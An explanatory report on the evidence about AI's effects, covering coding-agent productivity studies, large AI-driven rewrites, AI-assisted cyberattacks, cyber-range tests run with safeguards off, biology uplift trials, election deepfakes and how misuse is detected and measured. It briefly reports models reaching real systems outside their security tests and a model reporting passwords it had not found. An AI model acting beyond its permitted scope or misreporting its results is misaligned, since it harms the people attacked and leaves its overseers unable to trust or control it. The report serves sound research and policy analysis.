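Review and repairs could realistically take longer. In *Amdahl's law and agentic coding*, evnm notes that language models also write bugs quickly, so a feature may need more rounds of coding and testing. On the other hand, modest help with the other 70 days of the project would save more time than reducing coding time to zero.

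The formula describes a single project. A developer waiting for a review can start on something else, so a team's total output can rise by more than the speed of any one project does, until the reviewers run out of time.

### From written code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the gains of more than 100,000 developers from the first lines of code to finished software. They combined public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share projects, with Microsoft's internal data on who used its AI tools.

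GitHub's records cover several stages of software development. A developer saves a set of related changes as a commit, then proposes finished changes to the project in a pull request, which other developers can review. Occasionally, the team packages the code as a release for users. The study compares autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, with two kinds of agent. Supervised agents edit files while the developer watches, and autonomous agents take on a whole task and submit a pull request.

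Developers often take up a new tool when they are about to do a lot of work, so their output may rise after adoption even if the tool has no effect. To account for this, Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who had been about as active over the previous 12 weeks and had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They went back a year because developers who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately. They then compared how much each developer's output had changed from that developer's earlier average.

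With this design, the estimated effect of AI could still include the effects of other changes between the two years. As a check, the researchers repeated the comparison for tools without AI. Subscribing to GitHub Pro had no lasting effect. Developers who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, made 23% more commits, compared with a 109% increase with supervised agents.

The table gives the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

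| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | +30% |

The last column shows the paper's main result: coding activity rises by as much as 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. The researchers estimated the separate effects on partly different groups of developers, so they didn't observe the 180% rise in any one group. The 180% also includes commits by autonomous agents, which can't publish releases. Without those agents, commits rise by 145% and releases still rise by 30%.

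These are averages of each developer's percentage change, which was largest for the least active developers. With supervised agents, commits rose by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and 62% in the most active quarter. The total amount of code therefore grew by less than these averages.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work needed at each stage, such as reviewing a change or deciding what belongs in a release. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before with new effort, and the crucial number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero they are like left and right shoes, where extra left shoes are useless. The researchers' estimate is 0.25, which is close to that extreme. If the output of one stage grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, the next stage grows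 by:

**(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)**

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Applying the formula five times gives increases of 54%, 30%, 19%, 13% and 9% for the later stages, compared with measured increases of 51%, 36%, 11%, 14% and 10%. The close fit only mildly supports the model, since the researchers chose its two parameters to match these five results.

The formula also implies that unlimited code would raise releases by less than 10% if people did everything else as before. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, so if the formula is roughly right, the agents must also help with later stages. Demirer and colleagues conclude the same because gains in files, commits and pull requests were larger than predicted.

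### Other explanations for the pattern

Developers with AI might be splitting the same work into smaller commits. Demirer and colleagues found no fall in lines per commit, but this is weak evidence against splitting because agents tend to write longer code, so a commit that does half as much work could have as many lines as before. The number of files is more informative. With supervised agents, it rose faster than the number of commits, so the typical commit probably covered more of the project than before.

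The commit and release figures also describe different groups of people. To calculate a percentage change in releases, the researchers had to leave out anyone who had published none in the weeks before adoption. Of about 17,300 people who adopted the agent Claude Code, only 2,800 remain in the estimate for releases. Those who publish releases are probably more active than average, and active developers gained less from AI. But even the most active quarter made 62% more commits with supervised agents, about three times the increase in releases, so the difference in who was counted can explain only part of the gap.

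Releases may also have become larger. If a team that publishes monthly starts fitting twice as many features into each version, its users get more but its number of releases stays the same. The study doesn't measure quality directly, so 30% could understate the growth in finished software. Releases also increased gradually after adoption and may have kept increasing beyond week 30.

Weak demand is harder to rule out. Apple's App Store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New apps also increased on Google Play and in the Chrome Web Store, though not on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software. But the total use of each month's new apps over their first three months did not rise in any of the three stores where the researchers could measure it. They measured use by counting downloads, or user ratings for Apple. The share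 of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%.

People may be ignoring the new apps because developers didn't test and polish them enough, which would be another human bottleneck. Or the apps may be as good as ever, but people have no more time for them than before. Demirer and colleagues say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right. Weak demand doesn't explain well why gains shrink between lines of code and pull requests, long before any user is involved, though it could discourage a developer from finishing a product. Low usage figures can also hide real benefits. An app that someone builds for their own family will have few users even if it is useful to them, and the study leaves out software that companies write for internal use.

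Competition can cancel a gain even when people use the output. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide to AI as Normal Technology gives legal services as an example. If both sides in a lawsuit produce twice as many documents, each has more to read and neither is closer to winning.

### When tasks depend on one another

Amdahl's law treats the steps of a job as separate amounts of time. But in many jobs, a mistake in one task spoils the others, as when an otherwise sound legal argument relies on an invented precedent. Economists call this O-ring production, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the idea to AI, using a model in which the qualities of the tasks are multiplied together and a worker has more time for the other tasks when a machine takes over one.

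For example, suppose a worker has nine hours for three tasks, and the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it.

| Who does the tasks | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The worker does all three | 3 × 3 × 3 | 27 |
| A machine of quality 2 does one | 2 × 4.5 × 4.5 | 40.5 |
| The same machine does two | 2 × 2 × 9 | 36 |
| The same machine does all three | 2 × 2 × 2 | 8 |

The machine is worse than the worker at all three tasks, but giving it one is still worthwhile because the worker then does the other two better. Because the worker is now better at those two, giving the machine a second task isn't worthwhile. Whether to automate a task therefore depends on who does the other tasks, and comparing the worker and the machine one task at a time leads to the wrong decision.

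Adoption can also be sudden. In this example, a machine of quality 1.3 isn't worth using, while one of quality 1.4 takes over a third of the tasks. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, firms may have to automate several tasks at once for automation to be profitable, so a long period of low adoption doesn't mean that adoption will stay low.

Workers' income can rise under partial automation, because the value of everything else now depends on the tasks left to them. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on one another, common exposure scores, which add up tasks, overstate how many workers AI will displace. Observed exposure also adds up tasks. The machine in the example can do every task to some standard, so the job might be scored as fully exposed, but the best use of the machine makes the worker more productive. This is a theoretical result, and actual pay would also depend on demand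 for the product.

The prediction reverses once machines can do every task well. *Automation, Partial and Full* finds that people and machines then change from complements to substitutes, and the share of income that goes to workers starts to fall. The rise in demand for people during partial automation may therefore not last.

### How long the gap will last

Narayanan and Kapoor expect these obstacles to last. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, separates the invention of AI methods from innovation (turning them into products), adoption (the decision to use a product) and diffusion (the wider spread of use, which can require changes to firms and laws). Each of these has its own limits on speed. In a talk of the same name based on the essay, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades" and compares them with the electrification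 of factories. Many early factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old layout, in which shafts and belts carried power to every machine. The largest gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) argues that many of the obstacles to larger gains lie outside the model, so a better model can't remove them. It divides software development into deciding what to build, executing the plan and delivering the result, and argues that AI shortens the second stage while the other two resist automation however capable the model becomes. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan) discusses the need for some testing to happen in real use. Self-driving cars and travel-booking agents have to encounter real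 failures before developers can fix them, but customers may not want to be the test subjects.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples weakens their case. Nearly a year after OpenAI added slower "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day, which the two cite as evidence that access is different from use. But they also report that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically, so a single product change removed that obstacle for a very large number of people.

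AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. It discusses the essay's estimate that AI assisted with 0.5% to 3.5% of US work hours. By August 2026, workers reported using AI for 5.3% of their hours, a clear increase but still a small share.

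Change could also be rapid because capable agents could remove the obstacles themselves. Agents often fail now because they don't know a company's history and unwritten habits. A commenter on the forum post *Why software automation is hard* replies that new employees don't know these things either, yet firms replace experienced staff all the time. If an agent can ask questions and remember the answers, lack of context may delay it by weeks rather than decades.

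The large software rewrites of 2026 are the most striking evidence for this view. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving about 535,000 lines of code for Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to the programming language Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent, more than 800,000 lines, in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), in the newsletter Engineer's Codex, reports that the engineer who did most of the work estimated it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. Willison reports that a swarm of agents wrote Amazon's new emulator of its cloud services, making 29,684 commits in the first three weeks.

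These projects show that human review of every line, often the bottleneck in programming, is not always necessary. Nobody can carefully read almost 50,000 lines a day. But all three had the unusual advantage of an existing system that already defined what the new program should do. Most decisions about what to build had been made, and developers could test the new program against the old one. A company that wants a new product has no finished version to compare it with.

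Accounts of single long projects, such as rewrites, describe successes, and nobody publishes a list of the rewrites that failed. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, argues against dismissing these accounts as publicity, even when an AI company writes them. Total output is less informative. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) counts 225.8 million commits and pull requests by coding agents on public GitHub by December 1, but commits and pull requests belong to the early stages of the pipeline, where gains were already large.

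Some observations would help settle the dispute. If agents remove the obstacles, releases and use should start to catch up with code output soon after better models appear, even at old firms that haven't reorganised. If gains depend on reorganisation, new firms built around agents should pull far ahead of established firms that use the same models, and the queue for human review should keep growing. Court rulings or insurance policies that allow a model's decision to stand without a human signature would also support the view that gains will come faster, because they would remove an obstacle that Narayanan and Kapoor consider external.

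In Demirer and colleagues' data, the effect on commits among the first users of Claude Code rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that the better model mattered more than practice. Releases rose twice as much with supervised agents as with autocomplete, but commits rose three times as much, so the gap between commits and releases widened. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that the researchers expect improved AI to ease the bottlenecks. The study's activity records end in March 2026, before the year's largest rewrites, so repeating it with current agents would be a good test of that expectation.

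## Capability for misuse and misuse observed

People who use AI for legitimate work lose much of the gain because they have to check the output and answer for mistakes, but criminals can often avoid both. A company can't let an agent handle payments if it gets one in ten wrong, but a thief who tries to break into a thousand companies can tolerate 990 failures. A model that is too unreliable for legitimate work may therefore be good enough for some crimes, and slow adoption by businesses is a poor guide to how quickly criminals will adopt it.

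Averages are also less informative about harm than about productivity, because a few severe cases can cause most of the damage. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI helps with 10,000 frauds costing $1,000 each and one attack on a power company costing $500 million. A researcher who picked 500 of these cases at random would miss the attack 95% of the time and then estimate the total damage at about $10 million instead of $510 million.

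Offenders also hide what they do. They can lie to a chatbot about their purpose or avoid the large companies' products. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can remove its safeguards and run copies on private systems where their use can't be monitored.

Safeguards also affect how much misuse companies record. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's logs look the same whether people who are refused give up, in which case the safeguards have prevented harm, or switch to an open-weight model and cause the harm anyway.

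### Kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests with safeguards off | What a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards | Whether anyone would try, and how defenders would respond |
| Uplift trials | How much a model adds for people with a known level of skill | Real offenders, whom researchers can't recruit |
| Company threat reports | How particular offenders used a company's model | Offenders the company didn't catch, and those using other models |
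| Incident records | What happened to known victims | Attacks that nobody noticed or reported |
| Police and regulator counts | Whether reported cases are rising | Usually, whether AI played any part |

Bengio and colleagues find many documented cases of AI being used for scams, fraud, blackmail and sexual images made without consent, but little systematic data on how common or serious these misuses are. Documented cases can show that a kind of misuse happens, but measuring how common it is also requires knowing how many cases went unrecorded.

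Company threat reports have the same limitation. TechRadar's *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses* refers to the best-known one, Anthropic's account of what it called the first reported AI cyber espionage campaign. Anthropic said in November 2025 that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, though Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that turned out to be invalid.

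Anthropic could describe the campaign in detail because the attackers' conversations were on its own servers. If the group had used an open-weight model, it would have left no such record. Anthropic also decides which cases to publish, and a report of a thwarted attack is good publicity for its monitoring. Such reports are therefore strong evidence of how some attackers work, but readers can infer little from them about how many attackers there are.

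### Breaking into a simulated company

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. The model has to plan an attack, carry out many steps in the right order and recover when one fails. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. AISI reported that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. A newer version of the model later succeeded in six of ten attempts and completed a second range that no model had completed before. AISI said that both networks were small and undefended, and that the models began with access to them.

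The institute then spent five months on a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into it in every run they completed. The times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

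| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The five hours in Constantin's headline is the time GPT-6.2 Astra took in its fastest run, which cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do in its ranges before.

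The model succeeded in all twelve runs, but its true success rate on this network could be below 100%. A model with a 78% success rate would still succeed twelve times in a row about 5% of the time. Its success rate on other networks is more uncertain, because every run targeted the same one.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes other limits of the test. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a member of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra would not get the same results. The testers also mistakenly gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended. The models had no passwords, but they were in roughly the position of an attacker who already had a foothold. The next version of the range will test breaking in separately from moving around inside.

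The network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took 15 hours or more, long enough for an alert security team to notice the intrusion and cut off access. The model might also have been able to make its activity harder to detect, but it had no reason to try. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the model had less to search but also fewer ways in.

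AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models may be capable of more than this range required. That is a reasonable description of their technical skill, but their chances against a company with a security team could be lower than in the test.

Testing on a single network also makes progress look more sudden than it is. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed the attack and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, always did, but a model that completes nine tenths of an attack gets the same score of zero as one that completes none of it. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, used 226 challenges of varying difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of them (15%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%), which is a large improvement between two models in the same year but a smaller one than the single-network result suggests.

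Evaluators themselves have had trouble keeping up. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every eight months, which would multiply it by 2.8 in a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by February the estimate was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold a year, and that newer models had since outpaced even that. (This horizon is for 80% success, with a limit on how much text the model could process.)

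### The attacks that officials recorded

For most of 2026, officials saw much less change in attacks than in tests. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI would transform cyber operations within months. Software makers then issued security patches at record rates. But on September 22, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

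On November 3, Richard Horne, chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned of an unprecedented rise in cyberattacks in the coming months. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month. But experts had not seen attackers exploit vulnerabilities at a matching rate, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

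Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers using software built for red teaming, in which security specialists attack an organisation to find its weaknesses before criminals do. The attackers combined it with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that private security companies were also tracking a rise.

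The two November statements can both be true, because one was about exploiting vulnerabilities in general and the other was about attacks that used AI agents. But anyone relying on the official record in late September would have concluded that attackers had made little use of the new models, even though the NCSC later said the increase began that month. Victims need time to discover a break-in, and agencies need more time to connect cases.

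The NCSC found that the weaknesses attackers exploited were not new. AI agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly, learned at once from failed attempts and cost little to run. They were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, though the agency warned that future tools might be stealthier. It said standard security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

These attacks therefore had little in common with the Zero Energy test.

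| | Zero Energy | Attacks the NCSC described |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Two of OpenAI's strongest, with cyber safeguards off | Often cheap open models or illegally resold access |
| Targets | A network built to resist attack | Organisations with familiar weaknesses |
| Methods | Original research and purpose-built tools | Known techniques, used faster and at larger scale |
| Human defenders | None | Whatever staff the victim had |

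The lack of new methods is only weak evidence that attackers' models couldn't find any, because known methods may have been enough. During the summer, models from four AI companies reached real systems outside their security tests, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

Lower costs can increase crime without any new technique. Suppose an attempt to break into a small firm has a 1% chance of bringing in $50,000, or $500 on average. A criminal who paid a specialist $2,000 per attempt would lose money. If a model could do the same work for $168, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on a much harder target, the criminal would make an average profit of $332 per attempt and could repeat it thousands of times. (All the figures except the $168 are invented.) NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly judges that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals but highly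 likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

### Attributing an attack to AI

A stolen password works the same way whether a person or a program types it, so a victim often can't tell which one did. Very fast, exhaustive probing of a system suggests an AI agent. But if a criminal uses a chatbot to write a convincing email and does everything else by hand, the victim sees only a well-written email.

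Even when an attacker is known to have used AI, the attack might have happened without it. If a gang that used to attack ten companies a month by hand attacks 40 with an AI agent, AI is involved in all 40 attacks but accounts for only the 30 additional ones. If the gang uses the agent to save time and still attacks ten companies a month, AI is involved in every attack but hasn't increased the number of attacks.

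Official counts of attacks also rise for reasons other than AI agents. The NCSC handled 204 "nationally significant" attacks in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to Security On Screen's *UK experiencing four 'nationally significant' cyber attacks every week*. That increase came a year before the one the agency now links to AI agents, so a doubling alone would be poor evidence of their effect.

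Japan's figures rose more steeply. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate was about eight times as high, too large an increase to be ordinary variation. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) links many of the October reports to AI, and the timing fits the British account. But the regulator counts reports rather than attacks, and a breach at one supplier can lead hundreds of its customers to file separate reports.

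Kobie (2026) reports in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* that by December some security companies were turning away would-be clients because they could not cope with the rise in attacks. Those who described the overload gave AI as the cause, though not everyone in the industry agreed. Security companies have a motive to stress the danger because they sell protection against it, but turning away clients loses them revenue, so it is more persuasive evidence than a warning in their marketing. Together, these records make it likely that AI agents contributed to the autumn's rise in attacks, but they don't allow a reliable estimate of how much.

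### Novices in a biology laboratory

Biology has no comparable record of attacks, so most of the evidence comes from tests and trials. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The strongest models already outscored experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. Those tests don't measure whether a model helps a beginner do laboratory work, which two studies in February 2026 addressed in different ways.

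Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts, who had only the internet, on three of the four sets with expert results. But the models alone often did better than the novices who used them. The same pattern had appeared earlier among people who used chatbots for medical questions.

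*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a real laboratory. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and had their safety filters off. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

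The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three laboratory tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%).

| | Tasks on a computer | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | Accuracy | Completion of the core sequence |
| Ratio, with models to without | 4.16 | 0.79 |
| 95% interval | 2.63 to 6.87 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

The laboratory result leaves open whether the models helped novices, because so few people in either group succeeded. The interval includes effects ranging from a three-quarters reduction in a novice's chance of success to a 2.6-fold increase. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling in the odds of success.

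The researchers then combined the results of all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance. It gave a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that models helped at all. People with models also got further through the work, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The combined evidence suggests that the models of mid-2025 gave modest help and that a fourfold gain on these tasks is unlikely.

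The ratios in the table are only loosely comparable because they measure different things. Ratios also have less room to grow on easier tasks. On one laboratory task, 55.3% of people without models succeeded, so even perfect success with models would have given a ratio of only 1.8. The core sequence had plenty of room for a higher ratio but still showed no clear gain.

Part of the difference probably comes from skills that are hard to put into words. People can copy a model's correct answer to a question on a screen, but they have to carry out a laboratory technique by hand. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants who used the models more did no better on the task where the researchers compared use with performance, and 40% never showed a model a picture of their work. Better training or a better interface might therefore have increased the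 gain, and the models have improved since.

Participants in the trial had an easier task in some ways than an offender would, because they had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and worked on separate tasks without joining them into one project. The trial also tested only beginners. A trained biologist would need less help but could spot a model's mistakes, so the effect on experts could be larger or smaller. The researchers warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that the strongest models could enable.

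### Election deepfakes

Many people expected to see AI misused in elections quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), a review for the Knight First Amendment Institute, examined 78 uses of AI that the magazine WIRED had collected from that year's elections around the world. The review found no intent to deceive in half of them. One candidate who had lost his voice, for example, openly used a cloned version of it to speak to voters. For the deceptive cases, the review estimated that similar content would have been cheap to make without AI.

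The review is good evidence that AI was not essential to the deceptions that journalists found in 2024, but it can't cover fakes that nobody recognised or messages that circulated only in private groups. The cost argument is also weaker for ten thousand phone calls, each tailored to one voter, than for a single doctored video, because the calls would be expensive to make by hand. AI has also advanced since 2024. Bengio and colleagues report that, in experiments, AI-generated content designed to influence people can be as effective as human-written content.

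There is little newer evidence on actual use. Anthropic's estimate from before the 2026 US midterms is based on perhaps five conversations that broke its election rules, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about six to 47 per million conversations. This low estimate is also weak evidence about fake audio and video, which people make mostly with other products, and a single convincing fake can reach millions of voters. A request that breaks the rules, on the other hand, may never lead to a published message. Researchers could check whether the problem has grown by repeating the 2024 review for the 2026 elections, using the same criteria for including cases.

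### What zero cases in a million can rule out

Five cases at least give a rough estimate. For the most serious kinds of misuse, a company may look through a large random sample and find nothing. Suppose the true share of harmful conversations is p. The chance that a sample of n conversations contains none is:

**P(no cases) = (1 − p)ⁿ**

If a sample contains no cases of misuse, the highest rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the rate that would give a 5% chance of finding no cases. For large samples, this is very close to 3 divided by the sample size, an approximation called the rule of three. With no cases in a million conversations, the rate could still be as high as three per million.

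| Random sample with no cases | Highest compatible rate | Cases in a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 per million | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 per million | 3,000 |
| 100 million | 0.03 per million | 30 |

Even if a sample of a million conversations contains no harmful ones, a service that handles a billion could still have 3,000. That many rude poems would hardly matter, but if just one of the 3,000 helps somebody carry out a mass killing, the sample has ruled out almost nothing of importance.

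These figures assume a perfect detector. A detector that recognises only half of the harmful conversations doubles the limit to six per million. If offenders disguise their requests, it may miss the most capable ones nearly every time. A detector that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand would also raise about 1,000 false alarms in a sample of a million. If the sample contained three real cases, someone would have to read more than 300 flagged conversations to find each one.

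A company can search all its traffic or watch suspicious accounts more closely, as OpenAI does with accounts it considers higher risk. These targeted searches find more offenders than a random sample would, but they don't estimate how common offenders are.

### Motive, access and means

Records of use can miss severe harms, so evaluators rely on capability tests to warn of them in advance. But a model's success on a test can overstate the risk, because it doesn't show that anyone has the motive to cause the harm, access to a model that will help, or the other means they need.

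Suppose that 1,000 people want to carry out a serious attack. Of these, 2% can get both the necessary equipment and a capable model without safeguards, half of those try, and 5% of the attempts succeed. The expected number of successful attacks is 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.5. A better model that doubles the success rate raises this to one. If the success rate stays the same but ten times as many people have access, it rises to five. Capability tests and uplift trials help estimate only the 5% success rate, while the other numbers depend on intelligence work, controls on materials and how companies release their models.

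Access to the strongest cyber models is still restricted. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested, and gives a more permissive version only to approved security specialists. Even so, the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) and urged organisations to reassess their resilience.

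One reason not to wait is that access widens with time. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's finding that open models trail closed ones in cyber capability by four to seven months, down from six to ten. If the same lag applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November 2026, anyone could download a model with similar abilities between March and June 2027. AISI measured the lag on older models and easier test networks, so it may be longer for original security research. During the lag, defenders can use the restricted models to find and fix their own weaknesses.

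## Whether capability can be separated from the setting of use

GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a test network with its cyber safeguards off, but the public version would probably refuse to try. Whether the public version can hack a network depends on whether the safeguards count as part of the model. People have similar disputes about prompts, tools and users. The general question is whether a model has capabilities that stay the same regardless of who uses it, with what tools, and in what organisation. If it does, evaluators can measure them once and everyone can rely on the result; otherwise, a test score applies only to the conditions of the test.

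### What it means to say that a model can do something

One traditional answer in philosophy is that a person can do something if they would succeed if they tried. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt this answer to AI. In slightly simplified form, their definition is:

**A model can do X if there are some background conditions in which it reliably succeeds at X whenever an attempt at X is the best explanation of its output.**

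The background conditions include the prompt, the tools and any filters on what the model receives or produces. The model is only the trained network. Harding and Sharadin say the boundary between the model and these conditions is largely a convention. If evaluators always test a network with the same software, they can reasonably count that software as part of the model.

Harding and Sharadin suggest a test of behaviour, so the definition doesn't require a model to have intentions. If a model is adding 23 and 34, changing 23 to 24 should change its answer, but replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. A model told by a user to answer "57" to everything gets this sum right but fails the test. A model that has memorised a benchmark's answers also fails, because it will do worse on new questions of the same kind.

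Harding and Sharadin's account relies on the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence (the underlying ability) and performance (what someone does on a particular occasion). An expert on Ming vases who misses a forgery in bad light is still an expert. Similarly, if a model fails with one prompt and succeeds with another, only its performance has changed. They conclude that a fair comparison should give each model the prompts that suit it best, even if the prompts differ between models.

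The distinction also applies to refusals. Training a model to refuse requests for hate speech mostly changes how often it tries to write it, and has little effect on whether it would succeed if it tried. If a perfect filter blocked all harmful output, the product would be unable to produce any, but the model inside it still could. On this view, GPT-6.2 Astra can break into networks like the test network, even if the public product can't.

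The account has trouble with a model trained so effectively that no prompt could make it attempt the task. Most people would say such a model had lost the ability, although it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin suggest also requiring that the model could realistically do something that would lead to success.

Capability is therefore independent of any one user, but only in the sense that some conditions exist under which the model succeeds. One successful prompt can establish this even after a thousand have failed. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) notes that different elicitation methods can reveal different fractions of what a model can do. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) discusses a more demanding definition that specifies the inputs on which the model reliably succeeds. This definition is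 more useful to a buyer, who needs to know whether the model will work on the company's own requests, but it includes part of the setting of use.

Harding and Sharadin leave the question of what people can do with a model for separate work. *Capabilities* (2024), which tries to define capabilities of all kinds, says that both groups and individuals can have them. A person and a model could then together have a capability that neither has alone.

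### One model with three scores

Suppose a model judges whether an eviction notice is valid (the figures here are invented). Given complete case files, it is right 90% of the time. Tenants in a hurry type a line or two and act on what they take from the reply, and 60% of them reach the right conclusion. Trained advisers at a housing charity, using the same model, reach it 95% of the time.

The advisers' extra five points could come from asking better questions, which would mean the model was already capable of 95%, or from noticing its mistakes, which would make the improvement partly their own work. The charity could find out by grading the model's answers to the advisers' questions before the advisers correct them.

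None of the three scores measures uplift. If hurried tenants are right 45% of the time without the model and advisers 94%, the model adds 15 points for the tenants and one point for the advisers, so the group with the lowest score benefits most.

| Decision | Score that matters | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a city should put the chatbot on its website | 60% | 45%, for hurried tenants without it |
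| Whether the charity should buy it for its advisers | 95% | 94%, for advisers without it |
| Whether the developer should redesign the product | 60% | 90%, for the model with complete files |
| Whether a determined user could match a specialist | 95% or more | The specialist's score |

No single score, treated as "the capability", would help with all four decisions. A company that advertises 90% to the city is reporting a true result, but that result doesn't answer the city's question.

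### Why evaluators look for the ceiling

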